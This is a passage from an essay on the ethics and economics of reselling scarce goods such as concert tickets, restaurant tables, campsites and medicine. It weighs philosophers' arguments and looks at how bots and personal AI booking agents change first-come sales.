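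Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, gives much larger figures. It says Ticketmaster was blocking 566 million bot attacks a day in late 2025, fifteen times as many as three years earlier, and that it rejects 99.7% of the 25 million attempts to open an account each day. Live Nation is campaigning for new resale rules and has an obvious interest in blaming outsiders for fans' troubles. The attack figure also depends on what counts as an attack, since a single script can load a page thousands of times. The account figure is more useful. If it is right, about 75,000 accounts still get through each day, but nobody outside the company can tell how many of those are fake or how many real fans Ticketmaster rejected.

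### Tickets tied to a name, and exchanges at face value

A seller can also make a ticket worthless to anyone but the person who bought it. Miley Cyrus's 2007 tour sold out in about twelve minutes, and tickets with a face value of at most $64 appeared on resale sites, some for $2,000 or more. For the 2009 tour, the organisers kept prices low but tied each ticket to a credit card that the buyer had to show at the door, so resellers could no longer buy tickets first and look for customers later.

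Name checks make it harder for a parent to buy a ticket for a teenager, and for anyone who falls ill to pass theirs on. Banning resale can also leave seats empty. Bhave and Budish give the example of the 2012 London Olympics, where corporate sponsors held many of the tickets and often found out at the last minute that they couldn't go, so television showed whole blocks of empty seats. Checking everybody at the door takes staff and time. Hakimov and colleagues suggest checking a random few and turning away anyone whose name doesn't match. That would be cheaper, but somebody who bought a resold ticket in good faith might travel a long way and be refused entry.

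Named tickets don't remove the advantage of speed, either. Someone with fast software can still take a customer's name and card details before the sale and charge for getting the ticket. But resellers can no longer speculate on tickets that nobody has ordered yet.

An official exchange lets a ticket holder who has flu resell the ticket without making a profit. On Ticketmaster's Face Value Exchange, the artist blocks ordinary transfers, and a fan who can't go sells the ticket through Ticketmaster for what it cost. Live Nation reports that on Billie Eilish's 2025 tour, buyers passed on 5% of complete orders to someone else in states where the exchange was in use, and 40% in states whose laws prevent such restrictions. Blocking transfers should reduce this share, and some of the 40% must have been gifts or sales between friends, so the comparison doesn't show how much profiteering the exchange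 stopped. Like any cap at face value, the exchange also does little for a fan who decides late. It can work only if sellers can't choose their buyers, because a seller and a chosen buyer could agree on an extra payment elsewhere.

### What if every buyer has a fast agent?

In the laboratory, one reseller was faster than everyone else. Personal agents could make all the buyers fast. First come, first served might then stop working as people expect, even if nobody plans to resell.

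Suppose 200,000 people each tell an agent to buy one of 50,000 seats at ten o'clock. An ordinary queue roughly sorts people by how much effort they will make to get in, but here each person only has to write one sentence. All 200,000 requests arrive almost at once, and their order depends on people's internet connections, how quickly each agent reads the page and which requests the shop's servers handle first. The result is close to a lottery, except that a better agent improves the odds and a person clicking by hand has almost no chance.

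Users would then have a reason to pay for faster agents, and if they all did, nobody's odds would improve. Hakimov and colleagues compare the race for appointments to high-frequency trading, where firms have spent enormous sums on faster data connections. Budish and two co-authors proposed a similar remedy for trading, which was to collect orders and process them in frequent batches. Scripts would still beat agents of late 2026 in a race for speed, so for now agents are more likely to take places from people who buy by hand than from professional resellers.

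If agents accidentally turned queues into lotteries, people would no longer have to spend their mornings waiting, but more seats would go to people who don't value them much. In Leslie and Sorensen's simulations, effortless resale did far more good after a random draw than after a race, because there were more mismatches to correct. Such a lottery would therefore strengthen the case for letting fans trade tickets rather than banning transfers completely.

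A seller could do better by running the lottery on purpose. If a sale stays open all day and accepts one entry per verified person, it doesn't matter how quickly an entry arrives or whether a person or an agent submitted it. The seller no longer has to detect software, only to prevent anyone from entering twice, which Raye's list failed to do.

Cheap entry would still cause some trouble, because people might have their agents enter every lottery just in case. Similarly, in Stockholm, where the wait for a rented flat has reached 20 years, parents put newborn babies on the list. A deposit refunded when people turn up should discourage some of this, but it would make entry harder for those with little money to spare.

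A user whose agent watches a restaurant's site day and night is in a similar race on a small scale. If the restaurant collected requests for cancelled tables and drew one at random every hour, the agent would gain nothing by watching all night. Hakimov and colleagues think that batching requests this way, with identity checks at the restaurant, would also end the resale of tables. They add that restaurants may not care much who gets a table, and might even prefer the diners who will pay most.

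### Does an open race mean that the seller accepts resale?

All these designs have been public for years, so one could argue that a seller who still offers $50 tickets to whoever clicks first has accepted that some will be resold. The seller knows that resellers will come, gets the full price from them and could have held an auction. On this view, someone who buys four tickets to resell is only taking an opportunity that the seller knowingly left open.

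Bhave and Budish note that Ticketmaster has moved heavily into resale, where fees come to 20–25% of the resale price. They suggest that it may earn more by sharing brokers' profits than by eliminating them. A company that profits from resale has little reason to redesign its sales to prevent it.

But sellers have ordinary reasons to set low prices and hold an open race. Low prices keep fans loyal and halls full. An open race is easy to understand, tells buyers at once whether they have a ticket and spares the venue from checking thousands of identities at the door. A band can want all of that without wanting resellers, just as a library can keep its books on open shelves without wanting them stolen. Bhave and Budish themselves find it hard to believe that artists want resellers to profit from their low prices.

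The seller is also usually several parties. The artist may want cheap seats for fans, while the ticketing company that runs the sale earns a fee each time a seat is sold or resold. So the company may tolerate resale that the artist opposes. According to Live Nation, some states don't let artists restrict transfers even if they want to.

The argument that sellers accept resale is therefore strongest when a seller could prevent it cheaply and legally but doesn't. If a small restaurant knows that people sell its reservations and doesn't ask for a deposit or a name at the door, it probably doesn't mind very much. A stadium has a much better excuse, because it would have to check 50,000 people at the gates. Either way, the seller's attitude doesn't settle whether other buyers have a complaint, since they had no say in how the sale was run.

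## Is reselling at a markup wrong in itself?

Suppose a reseller breaks no rule. They stay within the purchase limit, use their own name and card, and buy from a seller who hasn't banned resale. If other buyers still have a complaint, it must be about the resale itself. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about whether this kind of trade wrongs anyone, though often about other goods, such as ice after a hurricane, human kidneys or factory labour. Some of their arguments apply to concert tickets much better than others do.

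### Both sides agree and both gain

Walter Block, a libertarian economist, defends the ticket scalper in *Defending the Undefendable* (1976), along with the unlicensed cab driver and the person who shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre. His case comes down to this:

1. The reseller and the buyer both agree to the sale.
2. Each of them prefers what they get to what they give up.
3. A trade that both sides agree to and gain from wrongs nobody.
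4. So resale at a markup wrongs nobody.

Most people who buy a resold ticket know what they are paying and could stay at home, so the first two premises are usually true. The third is doubtful, because a trade can harm people who take no part in it. Suppose Ben would pay up to $80 for a $50 ticket, but a broker buys it first and sells it to Ana for $150. Ben loses the chance to buy a ticket at a price he would have paid.

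Block answers that somebody has to go without. In his example, 30,000 people want to see a baseball game at the usual $5, but the ballpark holds 20,000, so 10,000 will miss the game however the tickets are allocated. A queue excludes those who can't take the day off work or who find hours of waiting especially hard. Block concludes that letting the price rise is the only fair way to choose who gets in.

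That goes too far. Block shows that a queue favours some people over others, but a price does too, as he partly admits. He argues that in one way resale helps the poor, who can start a business with $50 by buying ten $5 tickets and selling them for $45 each, a profit of $400. It also helps people who would lose more in wages by queuing than they pay in markup. In another way it favours the rich, which Block accepts as part of living in an economy that uses money. He agrees that it is unfair for the rich to get more when they owe their fortunes to government aid, though his remedy is to confiscate the fortunes. So by Block's account, whether it is fair to allocate seats by price depends partly on how people got their money.

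Block also argues that scalpers don't deserve the blame for high prices. He says that if $9 is the price that would exactly fill the ballpark, and 18,000 of the 20,000 seats have sold for $5, "simple arithmetic" pushes the other 2,000 up to $45, because the average has to be $9. But the average doesn't have to be $9, because the price of the last 2,000 seats depends on what the people still without one will pay. If demand falls in a straight line through Block's own figures, from 30,000 people at $5 to 20,000 at $9, nobody would pay more than $17. If the $5 seats had also gone to people at random, the rest would sell for about $15. Block is right that resellers can't charge whatever they like, but they still choose to buy the seats and collect the difference.

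### A bad deal and no deal

Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher, defends a more unpopular trade. Price gouging means charging much more than usual for essential goods in an emergency. Zwolinski (2008), in *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, argues that it shouldn't be illegal, that it isn't morally impermissible, and that it needn't reflect badly on the character of people who do it. Much of the later debate concerns an idea that the philosopher Alan Wertheimer named the nonworseness claim. Applied to tickets, it gives this argument:

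1. A reseller has no duty to sell anyone a ticket.
2. A buyer who accepts the marked-up price is better off than with no ticket.
3. If it is permissible to do nothing for someone, it can't be worse to make a deal that they accept and that leaves them better off.
4. So selling at a markup is permissible.

According to *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (Kates, 2022), defenders of the nonworseness claim apply it only to deals that are voluntary, benefit both sides and have no negative effects on third parties. A favourite example of Zwolinski and others meets these conditions fairly well. In 1996, Hurricane Fran cut power in Raleigh, North Carolina. Four men from Goldsboro, an hour away, rented freezer trucks, bought ice there at $1.70 a bag and sold it in Raleigh for more than $8. People in Raleigh were angry at the price, and the police confiscated the ice and fined the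 men. But Raleigh had more ice because the men came, and anyone who disliked the price was no worse off than before the trucks arrived.

A ticket reseller usually buys from the same supply as everyone else, much like a person who sits down on the last free bench in a park and offers to stand up for $5. A tired walker who pays is better off than if the sitter refused to move, but would have been better off still if the sitter had never come. Ana is in the walker's position, since she would rather have kept her chance of a $50 ticket than pay the broker $150. Ben loses his chance and gets nothing in return.

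So the nonworseness claim can't excuse reselling a ticket that someone else would otherwise have bought at face value. It can still excuse resale when a show doesn't sell out, because the reseller keeps nobody from buying a ticket.

This doesn't yet show that resale is wrong, because every buyer of a scarce good displaces somebody. A fan who buys two seats and sits in one leaves two fewer for the people behind, but few people would say the fan has wronged them. Kates defines a claim to a good as a reason why one person, and not anyone else, should have it. Ben had a chance at a ticket but no such claim. A critic of resale therefore has to explain why displacing Ben is acceptable when the buyer wants to see the show but not when the buyer wants to sell the ticket.

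### Profiting from need

Jeremy Snyder, another philosopher, objected to Zwolinski's defence of price gouging on behalf of people who can't afford the higher price. Extended to resale, his argument runs like this:

1. People should have equitable access to the goods they need.
2. Reselling a scarce good for whatever it will fetch puts it out of reach of poorer people.
3. It is wrong to profit by putting a good that people need out of their reach.
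4. So resale at a markup is wrong.

The argument fails for tickets because nobody needs to see a particular concert. Snyder (2009) limits his claim to goods "essential to living a minimally flourishing human life", and says efficiency matters only as a means of providing them. Music may well be part of a flourishing life, but a fan who misses a stadium show can still hear the band's music.

Exploitation may not require need, however. Wertheimer and most later writers define it as taking unfair advantage of someone, so a critic could say that the markup itself is unfair. The critic would then need a standard for a fair price, and face value isn't an obvious one, since the organiser may have set it low to keep customers loyal. Wertheimer's standard was the price in a competitive market. A resale site with hundreds of rival listings for the same show is close to such a market, so on his view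 a high price there is not exploitative merely because it is high. Someone who holds every Friday table at a restaurant has no competitors, so their markup is harder to defend by that standard.

Kates offers a different standard, based on who produced the good. If two neighbours bake a cake together, each has a claim to a share, whatever they might have agreed to accept, but a neighbour who didn't help has no complaint about being given only a small slice. Kates uses this to argue that sweatshop owners owe their workers more than the wage those workers accepted. The same reasoning gives Ana no claim to a cheap ticket, because she didn't help produce it. The reseller didn't either, and so is in a weaker position than the sweatshop owner, but buying is an ordinary way to acquire something one didn't make.

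Reselling medicine differs from reselling concert tickets because going without medicine can be dangerous. Brake (2020) argues that price gouging violates a duty of easy rescue, the duty to save someone from serious harm when doing so requires little sacrifice. Suppose a person has a spare inhaler, and a neighbour who is struggling to breathe can't get one elsewhere. The neighbour would agree to almost any price, but that agreement doesn't excuse charging it.

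Economists can reach a similar conclusion without using the word "exploitation". *Price gouging* (2025) models a price rise as a transfer from buyers to sellers, who may need the money more or less than the buyers do. If buyers need it more, a price cap may raise total welfare even though it allocates the goods less efficiently. This is more likely when sellers are much richer than buyers and when poor people make up much of the demand, as they do for essential goods. A rich collector who overpays for a trading card doesn't raise the same concern.

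Even for essential goods, it matters whether the reseller adds to the local supply. Early in the Covid pandemic, a Tennessee man named Matt Colvin bought 17,000 bottles of hand sanitiser to resell online at a large markup. He had sold only about 300 when Amazon and eBay began to restrict such sales. Like the men with the ice, Colvin was moving goods to people who would pay more for them, but very few places had sanitiser to spare in early 2020, whereas Goldsboro had plenty of ice.

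### A gift meant for someone else

A more promising objection to ticket resale concerns what the seller was trying to do:

1. A band that charges $50 for a seat worth $150 on the open market is giving the buyer $100.
2. The band means this gift for people who want to see the show.
3. It is wrong to take a gift that one knows is meant for other people and turn it into cash.
4. A reseller does exactly that.

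This explains why only the reseller does anything wrong, even though a fan who attends can displace Ben just as much. The fan is one of the people the band meant the tickets for.

The Public Theater in New York gives away tickets to its Shakespeare productions in Central Park to people who queue for them. Playbill's *Public Theater Moves to Curtail Scalpers in Central Park* describes advertisements from "professional line sitters" who would queue for a pair of tickets and hand them over for $125. The theatre tried to stop the practice, with help from the state attorney general's office. According to a summary by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, the philosopher Michael Sandel objects in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that paid line-standing turns a gift to the city into a tool for private gain.

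The premise that the low price is a gift is doubtful for concerts, although it once seemed to describe Bruce Springsteen's prices well. The Day's *High ticket prices cast doubt on Springsteen's values and bond with fans* reports that tickets to his 1984 tour cost about $15, half the price of Michael Jackson's that summer. Fans understood that he could have charged far more and took the price as a sign of the inclusive atmosphere he wanted.

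Springsteen's more recent prices are harder to see as a gift. Ticketmaster figures in Mediaite's *Springsteen's Manager Defends Sky High Ticket Prices* show that, for the tour that went on sale in 2022, 88.2% of tickets had set prices and the other 11.8% had prices that varied with the market. Some buyers paid more than $1,000. A reseller who buys one of the market-priced seats can't be taking much of a gift, because the organiser has already tried to charge what the market will bear.

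Other sellers have moved in the same direction. Sportico's *What Bruce Springsteen Taught Me About World Cup Tickets* describes organisers of premium events who start with high prices and release seats gradually. The writer used to compete with thousands of fans in the first seconds of a Springsteen sale, but recently bought seats from the venue for $240 on the morning of the show. Greene (2026) argues in a law journal that such pricing leaves fans in much the same position as scalping does, because they must pay an inflated price or stay at home. If so, fans may resent the price equally whoever collects the money, but they can no longer complain that resellers stole a gift meant for them.

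A low price may be less generous than it looks if the seller set it partly for commercial reasons, but that doesn't give everyone permission to take advantage of it. A supermarket hands out cheese samples to sell cheese, and a person who empties the tray into a bag to sell the samples outside still behaves badly.

The assumption that the reseller broke no rule raises a bigger difficulty. If the band cared who got the tickets, it could have said they weren't for resale, although, as with the open race, not saying so is weak evidence of consent. The objection is strongest when an artist has publicly explained that the tickets are cheap so that ordinary fans can come. It is weak against reselling a console whose maker set one price for the whole country and has never said who should get the first batch.

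### Money for adding nothing

People often call resellers parasites. Set out in full, the complaint is:

1. Resale doesn't create a single extra seat or improve the show.
2. The reseller's profit therefore comes out of other people's pockets.
3. It is wrong to make money without adding anything of value.
4. So resale at a markup is wrong.

Resellers provide a service by matching tickets to buyers and taking on some risk. Block describes the scalper as a paid agent for people too busy to wait in line. But the service can be worth much less than the reseller earns, as it was when the broker sold to Ana.

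The larger problem is the claim that it is wrong to earn more than the value one adds. Someone who bought a house in a neighbourhood that later became fashionable may sell it for twice as much without having improved it. The neighbours may think the owner lucky, and a government may want to tax the gain, but few people would say that the owner had wronged the buyer. Likewise, a reseller may not deserve the profit, and there may be good reasons to redesign the sale so that nobody can make it, but neither point shows that the reseller wronged Ben.

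The complaint is more serious when the reseller makes things worse overall. If someone books ten tables, sells six and leaves four empty, those four tables are wasted. The restaurant and the other diners can object to that waste, however hard the reseller worked for the money.

### Goods that should not go by price

Sandel objects to some sales for a reason that has nothing to do with who gains or loses money. Sandel (2013), in *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, distinguishes two worries about markets. One is fairness. Poor people may agree to a deal only because they are desperate, or a high price may shut them out. The other is corruption, by which he means that buying and selling can damage or displace values worth caring about. He gives the example of a market in children, which would be unfair to poorer parents but would also teach people to see children as objects. The corruption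 argument against resale goes roughly like this:

1. The purpose or meaning of some goods calls for sharing them out by something other than price.
2. Reselling such a good to whoever pays most treats it as ordinary merchandise.
3. Treating it that way degrades it.
4. It is wrong to degrade such goods.

Sandel's book applies this to campsites in Yosemite National Park. SuperSummary reports that resellers bought $20 sites and sold them for $100 or even $150. Sandel calls this "a kind of sacrilege" in a passage that Mises Wire, a libertarian site, quotes and criticises. He also discusses tickets to papal Masses, which were on Craigslist for $200 during Benedict XVI's first visit to the United States (Littlejohn, 2012). According to a review in America Magazine, church officials condemned the trade because they thought access to a religious rite should not be for sale.

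It is not obvious what reselling a campsite degrades. Sandel observes that a hired friend isn't a real friend, but that a bought kidney still works. A campsite bought from a reseller also still works as a campsite. A Mises Wire writer doesn't see why paying for a site would stop someone from looking at Yosemite with awe. Sandel could answer that resale damages the public's attitude towards its parks rather than one camper's holiday. That may be true, but showing it would take evidence that resale changes how people think of parks, which an example of an expensive campsite doesn't provide.

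The philosopher Debra Satz argues in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* that a religious person can buy a Bible without thinking that the price expresses its worth. She adds that even when a sale does reflect a crude way of valuing something, that isn't enough to decide whether to forbid it, and that fairness may matter more than corruption. Peacock (2023), in *Commodifying the Queue*, also finds Sandel's corruption objection to paid line-standing at congressional hearings unsatisfactory. On Peacock's own account, reducing inequality in the rest of society would remove the corruption.

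Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject Sandel's approach altogether. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, they argue that there are no general limits to the scope of markets. Roughly, they think that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. For example, since you may hold a place in a queue for your children, you may also hold one for a stranger who pays you. If a sale is wrong, something other than the money must make it wrong.

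If someone booked every Friday table at a restaurant and gave the bookings to strangers for free, the restaurant and its regular customers would still be annoyed, for much the same reasons as if the bookings had been sold. So Brennan and Jaworski seem right that the main wrong lies in taking all the tables. But hardly anyone would take them all without expecting to sell the bookings, so a norm against selling them can be useful even if the sale of a single booking is harmless.

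They also reply to the objection that selling some goods sends a disrespectful message. They argue that convention determines what a sale communicates, much as it determines what a gesture means. If a market would improve supply, access or quality, people should change the convention rather than ban the market. Sparks (2017) responds in *Can't Buy Me Love* that part of the message isn't conventional, because a sale always expresses a preference. Someone who sells a wedding ring shows that they would rather have the money. This is a fair point about wedding rings, but a broker doesn't insult anyone by preferring $150 to a seat at a stadium show.

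Sandel's fairness objection is harder to dismiss. He prefers queues partly because money is unequally distributed, while everyone in a queue has to wait. Cafe Hayek's *Jason Brennan on Michael Sandel on Queuing* (2013) reports that Brennan and Jaworski dispute that queues are more equal than markets. Free time is also unequal, as Block's example of the worker who can't take a day off shows. Still, free time usually varies much less than wealth, because everyone has the same number of hours in a day.

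Many people dislike resale whatever philosophers conclude, and sellers have to take that into account. The economist Alvin Roth calls this kind of reaction "repugnance" and treats it as a constraint on which markets can exist. According to Sandel, Roth accepts repugnance as a social fact and designs around it, for example by arranging kidney exchanges between pairs of patients and donors so that nobody has to buy a kidney. A face-value ticket exchange similarly removes the profit that other fans resent. Sandel objects that Roth doesn't ask which reactions are prejudice and which have good reasons.

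A survey experiment suggests that these reactions depend partly on the reasons people are given for higher prices. In *The Role of Economic Tradeoffs in Explaining Reactions to Price Surges*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022) asked 7,612 Canadians and Americans about unregulated price increases. People generally disapproved, often on moral grounds. They were more accepting when the question made the costs of price controls clear, and when higher prices would eventually give more people access to the goods. By that standard, people have much less reason to accept expensive concert tickets than expensive ice, because a high resale price can't add seats to the stadium.

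### From stadium seats to medicine

The objections add up differently for different goods.

| Good | Do buyers need it? | Is the low price a gift? | Does resale add anything? | Should price stay out of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium seat | No | Sometimes | Better matching, some risk | No |
| Collectible | No | Rarely | A little | No |
| Restaurant table held at no cost | No | Partly | A little, or less than nothing | Probably not |
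| Free public appointment | Often | Yes | Very little | Yes |
| Medicine | Yes | Sometimes | Only if it brings in new stock | Not entirely |

Resale is easiest to defend for collectibles, because the buyer a reseller displaces is often another reseller. A child who wanted trading cards to play with has a stronger complaint, particularly if the maker says it prints them for players.

Reselling a restaurant reservation is harder to defend than reselling a concert ticket, even though a dinner out is no more necessary than a concert. When the booking is free, the restaurant bears the loss if the reseller can't sell it, so the reseller can't claim to have earned the profit by taking a risk.

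Almost every objection applies to free public appointments. The people in Beirut who bought visa interview slots from resellers may have needed to travel urgently, and they were paying for something that the German government gave away. Littlejohn also lists Sandel's example of resellers in China who sell on $2 hospital appointments. An agency may reasonably want to put urgent cases first, but a high bid is a poor measure of urgency when some applicants have no money.

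Medicine is different again, because pharmacies sell it every day and few people think that corrupts it. The objection to reselling it is that patients need it. Someone who brings scarce medicine from a city that has plenty can reasonably charge for the journey and perhaps the risk. But someone who buys all the stock of the only pharmacy in town and doubles the price has made patients worse off in order to profit from them.

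### Tickets, tables and toys

A user who buys two concert tickets hoping to go does nothing wrong by buying them. They are one of the people the band wants in the audience. If they fall ill, selling at face value gets their money back and gives another fan the same bargain. Selling at double the price is less generous, but they didn't displace another fan in order to make that profit.

A user who buys four tickets to list at double the face value displaces other people for profit. This isn't exploitation, because nobody needs the tickets and buyers can choose among many listings. The remaining objection is that the user may be profiting from a gift meant for fans. If the band has kept its prices low so that ordinary fans can come, and the user knows it, the resale is at least shabby and probably a minor wrong. If the organiser charges as much as buyers will pay, the resale is hard to distinguish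 from ordinary trade.

Booking every Friday table to sell the bookings is the worst of these requests, even if the restaurant has no rule against it. The user prevents other diners from booking, faces no competition on price and leaves the restaurant to lose money on any booking that doesn't sell. Reselling one table would be much less serious, because other diners could still book the rest.

Buying discounted toys in one shop to sell in another is usually harmless. While the first shop has plenty, the nonworseness claim holds, because the user displaces nobody and the eventual buyers can decline to buy. Taking the last six of a popular toy in December displaces other families, but the objection about the gift hardly applies, since a shop clearing its shelves may not mind who buys them.

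## Does it matter how the goods were obtained?

A reseller who buys four tickets in their own name gets them the way a fan would, but one who buys forty through relatives' accounts hides from the seller that a single person is buying them all. Some people who say they object to scalping may mind the second reseller's methods more than the resale. If the methods are the problem, they should be just as wrong when the buyer plans to keep the goods, and a reseller who competes fairly should be doing nothing wrong.

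### From fast fingers to false names

People get hold of scarce goods by means that range from harmless to plainly dishonest.

| Means | What other buyers lose | Does it mislead the seller? |
|---|---|---|
| Being quick by hand | Slower people miss out | No |
| Having software watch all day | People who can't keep watch miss out | Usually not |
| Holding goods in an online basket | They can't buy goods that the holder may never pay for | Yes, about wanting to buy |
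| Using other people's accounts | One buyer gets several buyers' shares | Yes, about who is buying |
| Inventing customers | The same, often on a larger scale | Yes, and the seller can't reach or charge anyone |
| Defeating security checks | Buyers who respect the checks fall behind | Yes, after the seller has tried to keep such buyers out |

People used software to watch for restaurant tables before personal agents existed. Fortune (2014) described TableSweep, a free website that scanned fully booked restaurants on OpenTable every five seconds and took the first table that opened up. Resellers' bots can check 50 to 500 times as often. The Week's *It's not your imagination* quotes a New Yorker account of bots that check a booking app ten or even a hundred times a second.

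Holding goods in a basket is the first method in the table that can keep them from everyone. Many shops reserve an item for a few minutes while the customer enters payment details. A reseller can use that time to keep stock from other people without paying for it, perhaps while looking for a buyer. A fan who fills a basket and then decides not to buy also keeps goods from others, but briefly and unintentionally.

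A seller can contact a cousin who lends someone an account, but can't contact an invented customer. A manager at Double Chicken Please in New York told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that suspicious bookings often came with jumbled email addresses, disconnected phone numbers and invalid credit cards. When nobody turned up, the restaurant couldn't collect its $20 cancellation fee.

Defeating a security check goes further, because the buyer proceeds after the seller has refused. Some of these methods are also illegal. But even without a law, the methods at the top of the table differ morally from those at the bottom, and a theory of competition helps explain why.

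### When is it fair to beat other buyers?

Every buyer who gets a scarce good beats someone else to it, so beating others can't be wrong in itself. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), the philosopher Joseph Heath offers a way to tell when it is acceptable. He was writing about companies, but his reasoning starts with the example of runners.

If nobody trains for a race, the most talented runner wins. If the less talented start training three hours a day, the talented have to train too, and the same person may still win. The runners would be better off if they all agreed not to train. Heath argues that society still encourages them to train because spectators get to see a better race. Steroids cause the same escalation, since one athlete taking them puts pressure on the others to take them, but they also damage athletes' health. So rivals may try to make one another lose only under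 rules that make the contest benefit outsiders more than it harms the competitors.

The same test works for ordinary markets. When shops compete on price, the shops suffer and their customers gain. Buyers compete too. Heath points out that when a price is so low that there isn't enough of the good for everyone who wants it, some buyers will offer more to make sure they get it. That is bad for buyers as a group, but it benefits sellers, and everyone else can see from the higher price that the good is scarce.

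A race for $50 tickets does neither of these things. However fast the buyers become, the price stays at $50 and the seller receives no more. The seller can hope for a simple sale and a hall full of keen people, since those who care most tend to be at their keyboards when the sale opens. A race between people buying by hand serves that purpose reasonably well, but software that watches all night serves it badly because its speed shows very little about how much its owner wants to go.

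That doesn't make all-night watching cheating, but it may be what Heath calls gaming, which is using moves that the rules allow only because nobody thought of them or because a ban would be impossible to enforce. One example is athletes without asthma who take asthma medicine to improve their performance. Automated watching looks like gaming if a restaurant releases cancelled tables to whoever is looking and didn't anticipate machines that look all night. It is harder to call it gaming if the restaurant welcomes bookings from agents.

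Borrowed accounts and false names are easier to judge. Buyers who use them break the rules of the sale, and this helps them only if most other buyers follow those rules, since having ten accounts gives no advantage when everyone has ten.

It may not be enough to argue that anyone who joins an online sale in 2026 knows about bots and has accepted the risk. Heath discusses a similar argument, citing another philosopher, Arthur Applbaum, who observes that a used-car buyer may fully expect the dealer to lie about the car's defects, but that this doesn't entitle the dealer to lie. Applbaum's point applies best when people have no good alternative, and a fan who wants to see a particular band usually has to join whatever sale the organiser holds.

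### What people in a queue think others owe them

Stanley Milgram, the psychologist best known for his experiments on obedience to authority, tested how people defend a queue. In the 1980s, his assistants cut into 129 queues at railway stations, betting shops and other places in New York. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, the assistant always stepped in between the third and fourth person with a neutral "excuse me", gave no reason, and left after a minute or as soon as anyone objected.

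When one research assistant cut into a queue, nobody protested about half the time, according to Mental Floss. When two cut in together, people objected in roughly nine queues out of ten. Jarrett (2008) notes in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* that people were far more likely to react to someone who pushed in directly in front of them than several places ahead, although both delayed them by the same amount.

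In the half of the queues where nobody objected, people probably still thought the intrusion was wrong. The assistants hated the job and felt anxious and embarrassed, which suggests that they knew which rule they were breaking. People seem to leave it to the person directly behind the intruder to object. In an online sale nobody is in that position, and a person who loses a seat to someone with ten accounts never finds out who took it. A lack of complaints about a particular online buyer is therefore even weaker evidence that the others don't mind.

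Milgram's results don't show whether people in a queue care about the rule of first come, first served or only about their own place. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked fans who were queuing overnight for good spots on a concert floor how they would react to various intrusions. The fans said they would be as upset by someone who pushed in behind them as by someone who pushed in ahead. An intruder behind them would not have affected their own place, so they must have cared about everyone following the rule. However, the intrusions were hypothetical, and people who queue overnight for a concert may care more about queues than most.

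People accept some reasons for going first. In *Cutting in Lines*, Allon (2016) gives the example of airport security, where travellers let through someone who is about to miss a flight. A children's doctor in Haifa had a sign asking patients to let urgent cases go ahead. But Allon says people firmly reject cutting in when the queue is for a limited-time show or a rationed product. Those are the scarce goods that resellers want, and making a profit is a much worse reason for going first than catching a flight.

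This evidence counts fairly directly against borrowed accounts, which give one person several places in line. It bears less on automated watching, because when a restaurant releases a cancelled table to whoever sees it first, there is no line to cut. The closest equivalent is a waiting list such as Resy's Notify, which alerts subscribers when a table becomes free. An agent that checks the site every few seconds may book the table before any of them has read the alert.

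### The diner's agent takes a table too

A reseller's bot and a diner's agent both watch a booking site all day, which ordinary people can't do, and both take a table that somebody else would have had. If displacing people were what made the bot objectionable, the agent would be objectionable too. This is the parity objection, and restaurants gave it some support in the autumn of 2026.

In August, Resy banned an entrepreneur whose AI agent had been looking for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a Manhattan steakhouse. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, quotes the rate as "hundreds of times every hour of the day", which is close to the 720 checks an hour that TableSweep made in 2014. Jackson describes agents finding tables for date nights and doesn't mention any plan by the entrepreneur to sell the booking. Faisal (2026), in *AI Booking Bots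 Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, reports that Resy had to ban multiple accounts that used bots to get tables at the same restaurant, and Direct Message News reports that Instinct got some of its users banned from platforms.

The journalist Jay Barmann tried to book a table at Julius' Castle in San Francisco when the restaurant released its reservations at noon on a Monday in November. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) says that a month of tables disappeared within about 90 seconds, and he doubts that humans took them all. He may be right, but a few hundred people clicking at noon would look much the same. Customers had made similar complaints the week before about a one-night pizza event at A16, another restaurant in the city.

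New York restaurants had problems after AI bookings were made. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of Golden Steer, told Grub Street that these bookings were the most likely to be canceled and the most likely to contain mistakes, such as a table for five when two people were coming. Barmann adds that some customers responded to cancellation fees with multi-page, lawyerly emails questioning whether the fees were legal.

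Muse reached Britain on 24 November. Within days, Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reported that restaurants were struggling with automated requests by telephone and online, and that some were reconsidering digital booking. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answered a call from a realistic voice that said it was an AI when he asked. He told it never to call again. Jeremy King, who owns several London restaurants, said that diners would find it much easier to get a prime table by telephone. The article notes that there are no comprehensive figures for the disruption, so the evidence is anecdotal and comes from owners who had reason to be annoyed.

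None of these accounts depends on resale, and people can also pay for priority without it. *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025) reports that Kathleen Irwin of the New York State Restaurant Association complained to Columbia News Service about reservation resellers, saying that "only people who can afford to pay are getting the reservation". But Jackson points out that watching a site this closely will probably take a premium AI subscription. A diner who pays for a faster agent is then paying to get ahead of people who book by hand, just like a diner who pays a reseller.

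### Does resale make the displacement worse?

The parity objection is right about a single table. Whether the agent's owner uses the eight o'clock reservation or sells it, one other party misses out on it. The reseller could even claim to have done some good by selling it to someone who wanted it badly.

Defenders of the diner's agent can reply that a diner needs only one table on Friday night, while a reseller can take as many as people will buy. This makes one reseller much worse than one diner, but fifty diners with an agent each displace as many people as a reseller with fifty tables. The difference in scale is therefore a good reason to limit how much any one person takes, but not much of a reason to treat a single table booked for resale differently from one booked for dinner.

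A better reply is that profit attracts people who don't want the good. The Hustle's *In the battle for restaurant reservations, it’s diners vs. bots* found a Saturday table for two at Semma, an Indian restaurant in New York, on sale for $480. At that price, even someone who dislikes Indian food has a reason to compete for the table. Suppose 100 diners with equally good agents want ten tables that are free to reserve, so each has a one-in-ten chance. If 100 resellers with the same agents join them, each diner's chance of getting a table for free falls to one in twenty. All ten tables may still be filled, but on average five will go to diners who paid a reseller.

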